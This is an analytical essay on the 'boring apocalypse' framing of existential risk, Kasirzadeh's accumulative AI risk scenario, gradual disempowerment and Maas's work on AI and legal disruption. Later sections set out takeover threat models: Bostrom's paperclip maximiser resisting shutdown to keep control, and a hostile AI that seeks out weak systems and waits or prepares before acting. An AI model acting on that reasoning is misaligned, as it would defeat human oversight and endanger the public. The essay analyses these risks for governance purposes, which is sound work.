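# Kristian Cedervall Lauta's "boring apocalypse" framing and the governance of AI risk

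## The 2018 paper and its three components of risk

A "boring apocalypse" is a final disaster for humanity that arrives through slow, indirect or interacting failures, without any spectacular event. The phrase belongs to the study of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Researchers in that field have mostly studied events large enough to do the damage alone, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) argued that ordinary shocks could have the same result if they struck a weak enough society, and AI was one of their examples. This matters for AI governance because the remedy is largely technical if the danger lies mainly in the AI system, but law and administration matter more if a good part of the danger lies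 in the institutions around it.

Kristian Cedervall Lauta is professor of disaster and climate law at the University of Copenhagen and has been its prorector for education since June 2022. In 2017 he was a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to his university biography. He wrote the paper with Hin-Yan Liu, its first author, and Matthijs Maas, its third, when all three worked at Copenhagen. It began as a talk at the Cambridge centre's first conference on catastrophic risk, in 2016, and came out in the journal *Futures* in April 2018. It was reprinted in an open-access collection, *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024).

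### Same outcomes, more paths

The paper starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) counted a risk as existential if its bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail that life's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) placed risks on a grid, with the number of people and generations affected on one axis and the severity of the harm on the other. Existential risks fill the far corner, marked X.

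Liu and colleagues accept the corner marked X in Bostrom's grid, but they object that the grid sorts risks by how bad the result would be and leaves out how the world gets there. An asteroid strike and a failing food system would look alike if both ended in X. They acknowledge in a note that Bostrom drew the grid only to separate existential risks from lesser misfortunes. They think research that starts from X has drifted towards one kind of path, in which a single event leads directly and fairly soon to humanity's end. They agree that such an event would be enough to produce that outcome but deny that it is necessary.

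Liu and colleagues take their evidence from historians of collapse. Jared Diamond described the fall of societies as a slow process with many interacting causes. Niall Ferguson thought that civilisations can look stable for a long time and then collapse after a slight disturbance. The paper draws on both accounts even though they disagree about speed, so "boring" has to describe the causes of an apocalypse more than its pace. Past collapses were local and left plenty of people alive elsewhere, but Liu and colleagues argue that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one, so causes that once ruined a region might now ruin everything. This is plausible, but the historical cases cannot establish it, because none of them was global.

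Bostrom's view is also closer to the paper's than the paper suggests. His 2002 classification included slow paths as well as "bangs", or sudden extinctions. In "crunches", people survive but never regain or pass their former level, for instance after exhausting easily mined resources. In "whimpers", a very advanced civilisation gradually loses what is worth having. He warned that people underrate dull scenarios because such scenarios make poor stories. But he judged a crunch much less probable than a bang, while Liu and colleagues call the indirect paths "potentially more likely". Neither side supports its ranking with data, so both rankings rest on judgement.

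Bostrom set a harder requirement in his 2013 article. He wrote that even a complete collapse of global civilisation would probably end in rebuilding, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies much the same condition to AI scenarios, counting a catastrophe as existential only if preservation or recovery also fails. Liu and colleagues discuss at length how a society might collapse but say very little about why it would not recover.

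### What kills us and how we die

Liu and colleagues borrow three terms from disaster studies to describe the paths. A hazard is the outside source of harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in a social, political, economic or legal system that makes the system more likely to fail. They summarize the difference as "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". Hazard and vulnerability meet in the third term, exposure, which they call the "reaction surface".

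In the paper's example, a major earthquake creates a risk only where buildings, social life or institutions would give way in a shock of that size (vulnerability) and are in an earthquake zone (exposure). Moving a town out of the zone would remove the exposure even if its houses stayed flimsy, while bracing the houses would make them less vulnerable to equally strong shaking. This reasoning fits Lauta's background in disaster law. In *Katastrofer, ret og retfærdighed*, a short essay in Danish, Lauta (2020) argues that no disaster is natural, since people decide where to live and how to share out resources and power.

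The terms combine in a formula:

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Exposure

This three-part division of risk is standard. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the UN's disaster agency, also treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. But the UN's notion of exposure is easier to measure than the 2018 paper's "reaction surface", which nobody has proposed a way to count. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines exposure as the people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas, which an official can count.

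Liu and colleagues then move the word "existential" around the formula. In the version they attribute to the existing field it sits on the hazard: the event is so large that the other two terms hardly matter. They propose two alternatives:

Existential Risk = Hazard × Existential Vulnerability × Exposure

Existential Risk = Hazard × Vulnerability × Existential Exposure

In these variants, the hazard can be small, even a series of minor events that nobody notices, because most of the risk comes from vulnerability or exposure. Some hazard is still necessary, since even a weak system needs something to trigger its collapse. The variants don't include a test for when a vulnerability counts as existential. Without one, an existential vulnerability is whatever would let a small shock lead to an existential outcome, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

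According to a note in the paper, the formula expresses a relationship and is "not a mathematically valid equation", but an example with invented numbers can still illustrate its uses and limits. In this example, the chance of a severe new crop disease this century is 0.2 (hazard), the chance of it reaching the main staple crops is 0.5 (exposure), and the chance of the food supply then breaking down permanently is 0.4 (vulnerability). The product is 0.04, or 4 percent. Tighter laboratory controls that halved the hazard would reduce the risk to 2 percent, as would food reserves that halved the vulnerability or a wider range of crops that halved the exposure. To choose between these measures, a government would also need to know how much each costs and how likely it is to work, which the formula doesn't include. The formula treats vulnerability and hazard equally, so it gives no reason to prioritize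 vulnerability.

AI risk management usually uses a simpler definition of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines AI risk as the combination of an event's likelihood and the severity of its outcome. A regulator using that definition can ask how bad an outcome would be without asking how much of the harm comes from the state of the society it hits, a question that is hard to skip when using the three-part formula.

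AI safety research also uses the formula, but with a changed meaning. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the same three factors and specify that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems safe goals, reduces the hazard. Monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness research, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. These three research areas deal largely with the AI system, and only their fourth, "systemic safety", covers the surrounding institutions that Liu and colleagues focus on. Hendrycks and Mazeika also divide the product by the ability to cope, which might be zero after a loss of control over a strong AI. The 2018 version has no such term for recovery.

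### Sorting the weaknesses

The longest part of the paper classifies vulnerabilities and exposures. Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food, water and air almost without interruption. Passive vulnerabilities exist because nobody has acted, active ones because people acted badly or carelessly, and intentional ones because somebody wants them. For example, an intelligence service maintains an intentional vulnerability when it keeps a flaw in widely used software secret so that it can attack rivals later.

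The authors match the last three classes to legal concepts: passive to omission, active to negligence, and intentional to intention. They subdivide the passive and active classes by whether the weakness is built, institutional or cultural.

| | Passive (omission) | Active (negligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Built | No asteroid defence programme, though the technology exists | Security flaws in computer chips used all over the world |
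| Institutional | Too little public investment in food sources for a volcanic winter | Narrow bureaucratic interests that block cooperation on known risks |
| Cultural | A public that laughs off disaster scenarios | Deep distrust of authorities, which undercuts disaster response |

The classification is meant to be practical. Legislators can do nothing about the human need for air, but the authors expect law to have more influence over each class after that, up to the weaknesses that people create on purpose. They also think the analysis supports adaptation, which means making a society more resilient, alongside efforts to stop the hazard. That idea has since entered mainstream AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on disaster research and treats societal resilience as a further layer of defence, though it describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

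The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive is thin for institutions, and they classify similar failures differently. They list a general lack of global coordination on existential risks as passive, but failure to coordinate on a known risk such as climate change as active. The legal labels do not settle the classification, because in law an omission is a kind of conduct and negligence is a standard of fault, so a single failure to act can be both an omission and negligent.

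Exposures have a parallel set of classes (ontological, indirect, direct and intentional) and are also divided into exposure of society and exposure of nature. One example is New Orleans, where the US government spent billions after Hurricane Katrina on rebuilding a city that it knew would remain unsafe, and gave residents incentives to return. Liu and colleagues do not blame the residents. People stay in dangerous places for reasons of culture, history and livelihood, and governments also make decisions on grounds other than survival. Policymakers who treat exposure as an oversight will therefore misunderstand many of the people they are trying to protect.

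### AI as the worked case

When the paper appeared, the debate about existential risk from AI centred on superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and on how to align its goals with human interests. This is a hazard-centred argument, in which the risk comes mainly from the AI system and its capabilities or goals. Liu and colleagues call this work "worthwhile and necessary", but add that AI well short of superintelligence could contribute to an existential outcome in other ways.

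The paper's main example is surveillance. A system that combined automatic hacking, satellite and sensor data, advanced analysis and autonomous drones could find a rogue group working on an engineered pandemic, and so prevent an existential catastrophe. A totalitarian regime could use the same system to locate and repress its opponents. The system might also reveal nuclear forces that a state had believed safe from attack. Deterrence depends on each side being sure that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, so better detection could make nuclear war more likely, even with no hostile purpose behind it. Whether such a system lowers existential risk overall depends on who holds it and on what the nuclear powers believe about it, which a safety test of the software would not show.

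The other AI example is closer to the paper's title. It involves geopolitical disruption, unemployment from automation, widespread automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda, none of which is a catastrophe. Liu and colleagues suggest that together these could leave the public anxious about technology and distrustful of regulation. Governments might then pass rushed, counterproductive rules at home and cooperate less abroad, which would weaken the response to climate change and synthetic biology as well as AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh later developed a fuller version of this idea, accumulative AI risk, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).

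The passage's argument is thin. It moves from everyday harms to public distrust, then to bad policy, and finally to an existential outcome, but "Governing Boring Apocalypses" supports none of these steps with a case or a measurement. The examples are brief sketches, which show that the hazard-centred argument leaves something out but not how much.

### Hazard, vulnerability or exposure?

AI appears in three places in the scheme. In their summary of how human activity creates danger, Liu and colleagues list it with nanotechnology and synthetic biology as a technology that poses existential hazards. Their table of vulnerabilities includes misaligned, "apocalyptic" AI as an intended vulnerability, and their table of exposures includes AI, next to nuclear power, as an indirect exposure of society.

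This is partly defensible, because AI can play several roles in a risk, and one company's model could play all of them at once. An AI system that breaks into a power grid's controls is a hazard to the people who depend on the grid. If another AI system runs that grid and no engineer remembers how to run it by hand, the dependence is a vulnerability. Connecting more grids to such systems increases the exposure.

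Classifying misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability is harder to defend. The paper defines such a vulnerability as one that somebody maintains for a purpose, whereas a misaligned system has goals that depart from what its makers wanted. Unless a developer wants a catastrophe, misalignment is negligence at most, and by the paper's own definitions it belongs in the active class.

The misfiling stems from the difficulty of calling a human-made hazard "external". An earthquake happens independently of the town above it, so the hazard is easy to separate from the town's vulnerability. AI is harder to divide this way because people build the systems, choose where to use them and then reorganise their work around them. Other human-made dangers in the paper raise the same problem. Liu and colleagues use a physics experiment gone wrong as their model of an overwhelming hazard, but some pages later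 they class it as an exposure of society. They explain in a note that it counts as exposure because someone actively decides to run the experiment. Had they applied that reasoning to AI, they could have sorted decisions and effects instead of technologies. A model's capabilities would fall under hazard, the decision to deploy it under exposure, and people's resulting dependence on it under vulnerability.

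If the invented figures represent an AI risk of 4 percent, a decision to slow deployment might halve both the exposure and the dependence, reducing the product to 1 percent. A hasty release could raise all three factors. Because the factors change together for AI, a regulator who treats them as independent will misjudge what a measure achieves. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related objection, that multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access in every case hides differences between mechanisms.

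The everyday harms can be classified more simply as risk factors. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes this concept from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a risk factor as something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or weakens the response to one, but is not necessarily an existential risk itself. AI-driven distrust easily fits that description. However, this classification gives less detail, because it does not indicate whether to change the technology, its deployment or the institutions around it.

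### The limits its authors set

Liu and colleagues are most critical of remedies that look complete, such as expanding vaccine production capacity and subsidizing technical AI safety research. They accept that such fixes may be indispensable, but fear that governments short of will or attention will adopt the easy measure and stop there, which would provide only "symbolic" safety. They even suggest that concentrating on direct hazards could leave humanity more fragile than before. That would require work on hazards to crowd out work on institutions, and the paper gives no example of this.

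They are equally suspicious of their own proposals. Attempts to reduce vulnerability can cause new harm, which they call iatrogenesis, the medical term for injury caused by the healer. A surveillance system that stops a pandemic but unsettles nuclear deterrence would be an example. A wider view of existential risk also brings in all the ordinary failings of politics and administration, and this added complexity makes any response harder to frame. They leave "open for discussion" whether the wider view is worth the added complexity.

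Their remaining caveat bears most directly on AI. Some hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and the only defence is to deal with the hazard itself. Their examples are the physics disaster and the possibility that the universe is a simulation which someone switches off. They do not include superintelligence, but they describe the concern about AI as a system that would outmanoeuvre every human attempt to persuade, control or coerce it. If such a system is possible, sturdier institutions might help prevent people from building or releasing it, but would offer little protection afterwards.

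## A scenario of slow collapse compared with sudden AI takeover

The 2018 paper only sketched how everyday AI harms might add up to an existential outcome. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, described such a path in detail in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which compares two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a very advanced AI system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends in extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI wear down society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

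This is close to what Liu and colleagues had in mind, but the similarity is not evidence that the article drew on their 2018 paper. The January 2025 preprint acknowledges feedback from Maas but does not include the 2018 paper in its reference list. The article was published in *Philosophical Studies* on 30 March 2025, according to the journal's page.

Liu and colleagues borrowed from disaster studies, whereas Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. In her account, a small disturbance spreads along the links between the parts and grows as one failure overloads the next part or feeds back on itself. Past some threshold, the whole system changes state abruptly. One of her examples is a power station whose failure cascades through a grid. She applies the same reasoning to the economy, politics and the military, which she treats as connected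 subsystems of one global system.

### The storm of 2040

Her illustration is a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER". It takes place in 2040, in a world where AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Its figures are fictional and she does not offer them as forecasts. The letters stand for these harms:

| Letter | Harm | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| M | Manipulation | AI assistants adapt their persuasion to each person, and false material makes rational public debate nearly impossible |
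| I | Insecurity threats | Criminals turn household devices into networks that attack infrastructure, small laboratories design pathogens with AI, and people can no longer tell genuine messages from fakes |
| S, T | Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies as well as authoritarian states monitor people on a mass scale, and citizens censor themselves because somebody might be watching |
| E | Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared |
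| R | Rights infringement | People lose privacy and other protections against the state and against companies |

Each harm weakens institutions by taking away something people need to deal with the others. A government facing mass unemployment has to persuade the public to accept a costly response, which is difficult once people distrust official information and fear government surveillance. Some harms also reinforce themselves. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it.

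A cyberattack then brings down power grids on three continents, leaving billions of people without electricity. Financial markets, already distorted by AI-driven manipulation, collapse. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI errors that were tolerable in calm conditions now disrupt healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

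Kasirzadeh distinguishes the storm from a takeover by the source, spread and development of the harm. In a takeover, the harm comes from a single superintelligent system and spreads because nearly all infrastructure depends on that system. Change runs in one direction, with the AI system driving it and society adjusting. In the storm, the harm comes from many local sources whose effects compound, and it spreads through selective links between separate systems. The economy, politics and technology all influence one another as it develops.

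The attack that triggers the collapse is a weakness in the scenario. Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could set off the cascade once societies are fragile enough, but a simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a historic disaster even in a healthy society. To show that the accumulated harms caused the collapse, the scenario would need to include a world without manipulation, mass surveillance and unemployment that recovers from the same attack. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated harms and how much from the attack.

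*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the line between the hypotheses differently than she does. It calls a systemic failure decisive if an identifiable incident pushes the system past a tipping point, even where "the underlying vulnerability builds up beforehand". By that definition, MISTER is a decisive risk. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects what regulators do. A regulator who classifies MISTER as a decisive risk will look for ways to stop the cyberattack, while one who classifies it as an accumulative risk will look at the years before the attack.

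### Losing influence without a collapse

Two related accounts do not require a triggering event. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea of structural AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). People usually sort AI dangers into accidents and misuse, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, meaning the system that failed or the person who abused it. AI can also change the incentives of everyone involved. The surveillance system in the 2018 paper is an example, since it could destabilize nuclear deterrence without any malfunction or misuse. Unlike Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, structural risk identifies a kind of cause without specifying how events unfold. A structural change might contribute to a slow accumulation of harms or a sudden war, or do only limited damage.

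Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed the other account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises it by domain. In the economy, AI replaces human workers and then human decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated content comes to shape what people believe and value. In politics, an effective bureaucracy run by AI no longer depends on democratic participation. People lose influence over all three until they effectively cannot regain it.

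In this story, the grids could stay up and the economy could grow, so a society that withstood every shock in Kasirzadeh's scenario might still end up disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly distinguish existential harm caused by a catastrophe from existential harm caused by gradual loss of agency. Measures that help a society absorb shocks, such as spare generating capacity, address only the first kind.

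*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the accounts of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit as one risk, "gradual or accumulative loss of control". In its model, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The hazard at the start of this chain is AI that does many tasks well. Most people want such AI, and governments will not ban it for being useful as they can ban a pathogen for being dangerous. Most risk management therefore has to happen later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and provides for people without work. This is the strongest practical reason for looking beyond the AI system.

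Jedlička objects that both slow scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the risk worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements against AI or a change in how people interpret what is happening to them. This is nearly true of Kasirzadeh's account, although resistance does appear in her discussion of surveillance, but only as a reason for governments to tighten control. Jedlička's evidence is a set of historical analogies, which he calls mainly heuristic, and they cannot show that resistance would come in time or help. He himself expects that social conflict over AI could be among the most serious disruptions.

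### The case for starting with the AI system

The hazard-centred argument rests on two theses that Bostrom developed, which Kasirzadeh sets out before offering her alternative. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so high intelligence does not guarantee good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals call for similar intermediate steps, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without hostility towards anyone, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, and to seize any useful matter, including human bodies.

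The argument is strongest on recovery. Bostrom required anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why people would not rebuild. Survivors can rebuild once an earthquake ends, but a superintelligent system with a reason to stay in control would keep working against any attempt to do so. That would explain why the collapse was permanent, and the slow scenarios include no comparable obstacle to rebuilding. Liu and colleagues allowed for cases like AI takeover with their caveat that some hazards are too large for sturdier institutions to matter.

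Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, the philosopher who introduced risk factors, as writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". This definition can cover a slow collapse despite requiring a sudden moment, because Ord is describing the point at which humanity's prospects are lost, and a long decline can also reach that point. In the MISTER scenario, it comes sometime after the blackout.

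Timing is another reason to start with the AI system. Rebuilding trust in public institutions or finding new work for displaced workers takes many years. If an AI system capable of a takeover arrives well before 2040, the year of Kasirzadeh's storm scenario, these efforts may come too late. But rapid AI progress would also make social harms accumulate faster, because institutions cope worse with job losses over three years than with the same losses over fifteen.

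Some repairs may be quick enough to matter even if AI advances fast. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends more resilient food supplies, secure supply chains for medicines, and backup power. One reason is that officials facing a rogue AI system might have to shut down networks or electricity that people depend on. They are more likely to give that order if they know the public can get through the shutdown. These measures against vulnerability therefore also make the hazard easier to contain, which weakens the idea that governments must choose between the two goals.

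### Why an adversary changes the sum

A further difficulty is that the formula multiplying hazard, vulnerability and exposure comes from work on disasters such as earthquakes, which do not target weak points. A hostile AI system might. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a "threat" as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. When a hazard is a threat, the factors are not independent, because the weak points determine where the attack falls.

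In a hypothetical country, two of ten critical systems are badly defended, and an attack succeeds only against those two. A shock that strikes one system at random has a 20 percent chance of hitting a weak one, and repairing one of the two cuts that chance to 10 percent. An attacker that can inspect all ten systems will choose a weak one, so its chance of success stays at 100 percent until both are repaired.

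Vulnerability therefore matters a great deal against a capable adversary, but repairing only some weaknesses helps much less than the formula suggests. An adversary can also create weaknesses, for example by using the kind of manipulation Kasirzadeh describes to turn the public against those who could stop it. Still, real attackers have limits, and each repair may slow them down and make them more likely to be noticed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds that visible resilience could deter a system considering a takeover by making it less sure of success. This might work against a system roughly as capable as its human opponents, but a much more capable one would have less reason for doubt and could wait for a better moment or prepare first.

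Hendrycks and Mazeika's work helps test how one-sided technical AI safety is. Kasirzadeh cites them both for separating existential from ordinary risks and for going beyond the decisive view, and there are grounds for both. They warn against tracing every failure to a single "root cause", because modern systems are full of feedback loops and indirect causes. Their list of speculative hazards includes enfeeblement, in which people hand over so many important functions to machines that they no longer know how to govern themselves, and eroded epistemics, in which misinformation and persuasive AI make humanity less rational. Liu and colleagues would call most of this vulnerability. By listing it with deception and power-seeking, Hendrycks and Mazeika bring social decline into AI safety but blur the difference between the hazards a society faces and its vulnerability to them.

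They measure safety in "nines of reliability". If *p* is the probability that nothing goes wrong, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90 percent reliability is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. On the simplifying assumption that existential catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, each extra nine makes one ten times less likely and lets civilisation last ten times longer on average. The accumulative hypothesis denies that the rate is constant. If resilience is wearing away, a society with four nines this decade may have three in the next although no AI system has become more dangerous.

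### Could people rebuild?

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Like Liu and colleagues, she replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

This shows that a collapse could spread, which is only half of what she needs. Sienicki and Sienicki write the existential risk that runs through a catastrophe as

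p(existential) = p(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss once the catastrophe has happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a global collapse is 10 percent and Q is 90 percent. The existential risk is 1 percent. If tighter connections double the chance of collapse, the risk rises to 2 percent. It reaches 10 percent only if those connections also cut Q to 50 percent, and Kasirzadeh gives no evidence about Q. COVID-19 is an awkward example here, because the world recovered from most of the disruption within a few years. She could have argued that past societies rebuilt with help from neighbours who had not collapsed, and that a worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours. That would make recovery slower, but it would still not make it impossible.

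The other objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions well enough to use the model. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is an advantage, since the paperclip story is simple only because it leaves out how AI interacts with the rest of the world. Her reply defends the model's realism but doesn't answer the objection that it is too hard to use. She proposes using computer simulations to study how the harms interact, but leaves this to future research.

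Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a better case for accepting the complexity. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they criticise existential risk research for relying on threat-based models, in which researchers add up the expected damage from a selection of hazards and ask whether the total would kill everyone. Real hazards interact with one another, with a society's weaknesses and with its responses, so the sum leaves out much of the danger. They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate direct existential risks from risk factors, given that economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, using Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI needs more causal mechanisms.

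But this scepticism also counts against the slow scenarios. If next year's GDP is hard to predict, a chain of events from deepfakes through a blackout to world war is harder. Cremer and Kemp complain that speculation about ways to kill everyone has favoured AI over climate change, for which there is far more data. MISTER is also speculation about AI. Their argument supports studying several paths at once, but not Kasirzadeh's claim that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. That claim would need evidence about both paths.

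### Central control and scattered monitoring

Kasirzadeh proposes different governance institutions for each hypothesis. For decisive risk, she proposes central oversight modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. She would address accumulative risk through many bodies that each monitor one sector and share data with the others, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. She would use both approaches together.

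Dividing the labour this way is sensible, but the arrangements can work against each other. Cremer and Kemp point out that an authoritarian state could take over the extreme surveillance that Bostrom has discussed as a protection against existential threats. Strict control of what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk could then add to two of the risks in her MISTER list, surveillance and rights infringement. A treaty that only inspected large computing centres would carry less of this danger than one that monitored everyone who uses AI.

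A more basic problem with scattered monitoring is that the sector bodies could record every harm in the scenario without knowing when to intervene. They are supposed to notice when accumulated harms approach a critical threshold, but Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and how to calculate the combined effect of many small harms. She suggests that expert consensus, historical precedent and constant monitoring could help set the thresholds. Precedent will not help much, since no global civilisation has collapsed before. Her diagram of the accumulative path also includes temporary recoveries, so a few good years would not show that the danger had passed. A banking regulator can order a bank to raise more capital when its reserves fall below a fixed ratio, but an AI monitoring body does not yet have such a ratio for public trust.

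## Matthijs Maas on how AI disrupts law

The 2018 paper relies on law to make societies less vulnerable, and Kasirzadeh's monitoring bodies would need legal powers. Both proposals assume that law keeps functioning as AI spreads. Matthijs Maas, the 2018 paper's third author, has since spent much of his career studying why it might not. In his Copenhagen dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change* (2020), he examined how to govern AI as it changes, through institutions that AI may also change. He is now a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), according to its profile page, *Dr Matthijs M. Maas*.

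### Accidents that no design can rule out

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, applied to AI a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators cannot observe directly, so they have to infer the cause of a fault from how the whole system behaves. In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one immediately affects the next. Operators can often cope with a complex system if they have time to think, or with a fast one if its workings are easy to understand. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because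 they come from the structure of the system.

Maas argues that many AI systems have both properties, perhaps to a greater degree than nuclear plants or aircraft. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so operators may fail to recognise near misses and learn from them. AI systems that trade shares or fight through computer networks react to one another faster than a person can step in. Competition makes this worse, because a company or an army that slows its system down for safety may lose to one that does not.

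The usual remedies can add to the problem. A backup sensor or an automatic shutdown is one more part that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly, and people who trust it may take greater risks. Human supervision has a similar weakness. Maas cites the Patriot air-defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Gulf War to show how operators who are nominally in control can approve a machine's mistakes out of habit. A law that only requires a human in the loop might therefore do little more than give people someone to blame when the system fails.

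He recommends giving AI systems more slack, making them easier to interpret, and limiting their speed or autonomy outside the settings they were built for. He also wants companies to share incident reports and use a variety of AI designs, so that one flaw does not affect every system at once. Much of this would reduce what the 2018 paper calls vulnerability, although the article does not use that scheme or include the paper in its references.

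Even if AI accidents are unavoidable, they could still be rare or minor, and Maas gives no figures for how often they happen. The error rate he cites, 15 to 50 mistakes per thousand lines of code, is for software in general. He also makes exceptions for slower decisions such as criminal sentencing, where people have time to catch a mistake, and for sectors such as healthcare, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe. His call for incident reports is hard to reconcile with his point about near misses, because people can't report incidents they don't notice.

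### When law is the thing at risk

If accidents are unavoidable, courts and legislators have to assign responsibility afterwards and revise the rules. Liu, Maas and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, argued that AI can also interfere with this work. Its six authors included the legal scholar John Danaher but not Lauta. The 2018 paper had treated law mainly as a remedy, but the 2020 paper cites it in a footnote and applies its terms to law itself. In those terms, AI may be only a hazard, and whether the legal order fails depends on its own vulnerabilities and exposure.

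Their model starts with a new capability, or "affordance," that a technology gives someone. Three obstacles can keep a capability out of use. Nobody may have invented the technology, nobody may have noticed what it can do, or people may have noticed but refrain on moral or political grounds. Governments had long wanted to watch whole populations, for example, and AI combined with modern sensors removed the technical obstacle. When the article appeared, serious objections were the only obstacle left to a proposal to connect AI to US nuclear forces. Because the obstacles can disappear at different times, one invention may disrupt law repeatedly, sometimes long after it first appears.

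The "disruptive moment" comes next, when lawyers or officials see the new behaviour as a problem that existing rules do not handle. Three responses can follow, which Maas had already distinguished in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019).

In legal development, legislators or courts adapt the rules. Some scholars think a loophole in US company law would let an AI system control a limited liability company. A legislature could close that loophole. Harder cases, such as military AI that tracks a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, might need a new treaty. The 2018 paper also discussed this threat to deterrence.

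In legal displacement, technology takes over work that law used to do. Police could use speed cameras and facial recognition to find drivers who break traffic rules, and a computer could impose the penalties. At the extreme, the state would not need the rule, because the technology would make the forbidden act impossible.

Legal destruction happens when attempts to regulate keep failing. Many commentators have called for a global treaty on cyberweapons, but it is hard to prove who launched an attack or to check that states are complying, and governments are deadlocked. Existing rules then lose authority even if nobody repeals them. In a rarer and more speculative form, AI helps people evade or defy the law in general, for instance by making it easier for them to hide from automated surveillance or discredit what the state tells the public.

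A single technology can set off all three responses. Drones require new rules on liability and no-fly zones, give the police new means of surveillance, and help gangs smuggle drugs, so "AI weakens law" is too simple a summary. Liu, Maas and colleagues accept that in many areas new technology seems to favour the state. A police force with facial recognition may enforce more of the law while legal checks on the police weaken.

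The model also includes feedback, in which failed reform erodes the rule and leaves a less coherent legal system that copes worse with the next disruption. This resembles the slow, interacting failures in the 2018 paper, but the link is an inference, since the 2020 article is about the decline of legal systems and does not estimate the danger to humanity. Liu, Maas and colleagues concede that the model does not show which response is likely in a given case, or how to recognise a disruptive moment as it happens. The model is therefore more useful for classifying past cases than for predicting new ones.

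### Why deepfake bans treat symptoms

Deepfakes, which are realistic false images and recordings made with AI, emerged in 2017. Two years later, Virginia banned their use in non-consensual pornography, and California and China passed their own bans. Liu, Maas and colleagues call such laws an important step but think they deal with symptoms. A rule about AI-generated video does not cover cruder "cheap fakes", which can also deceive people, or fake text, which propagandists may find more useful than fake video.

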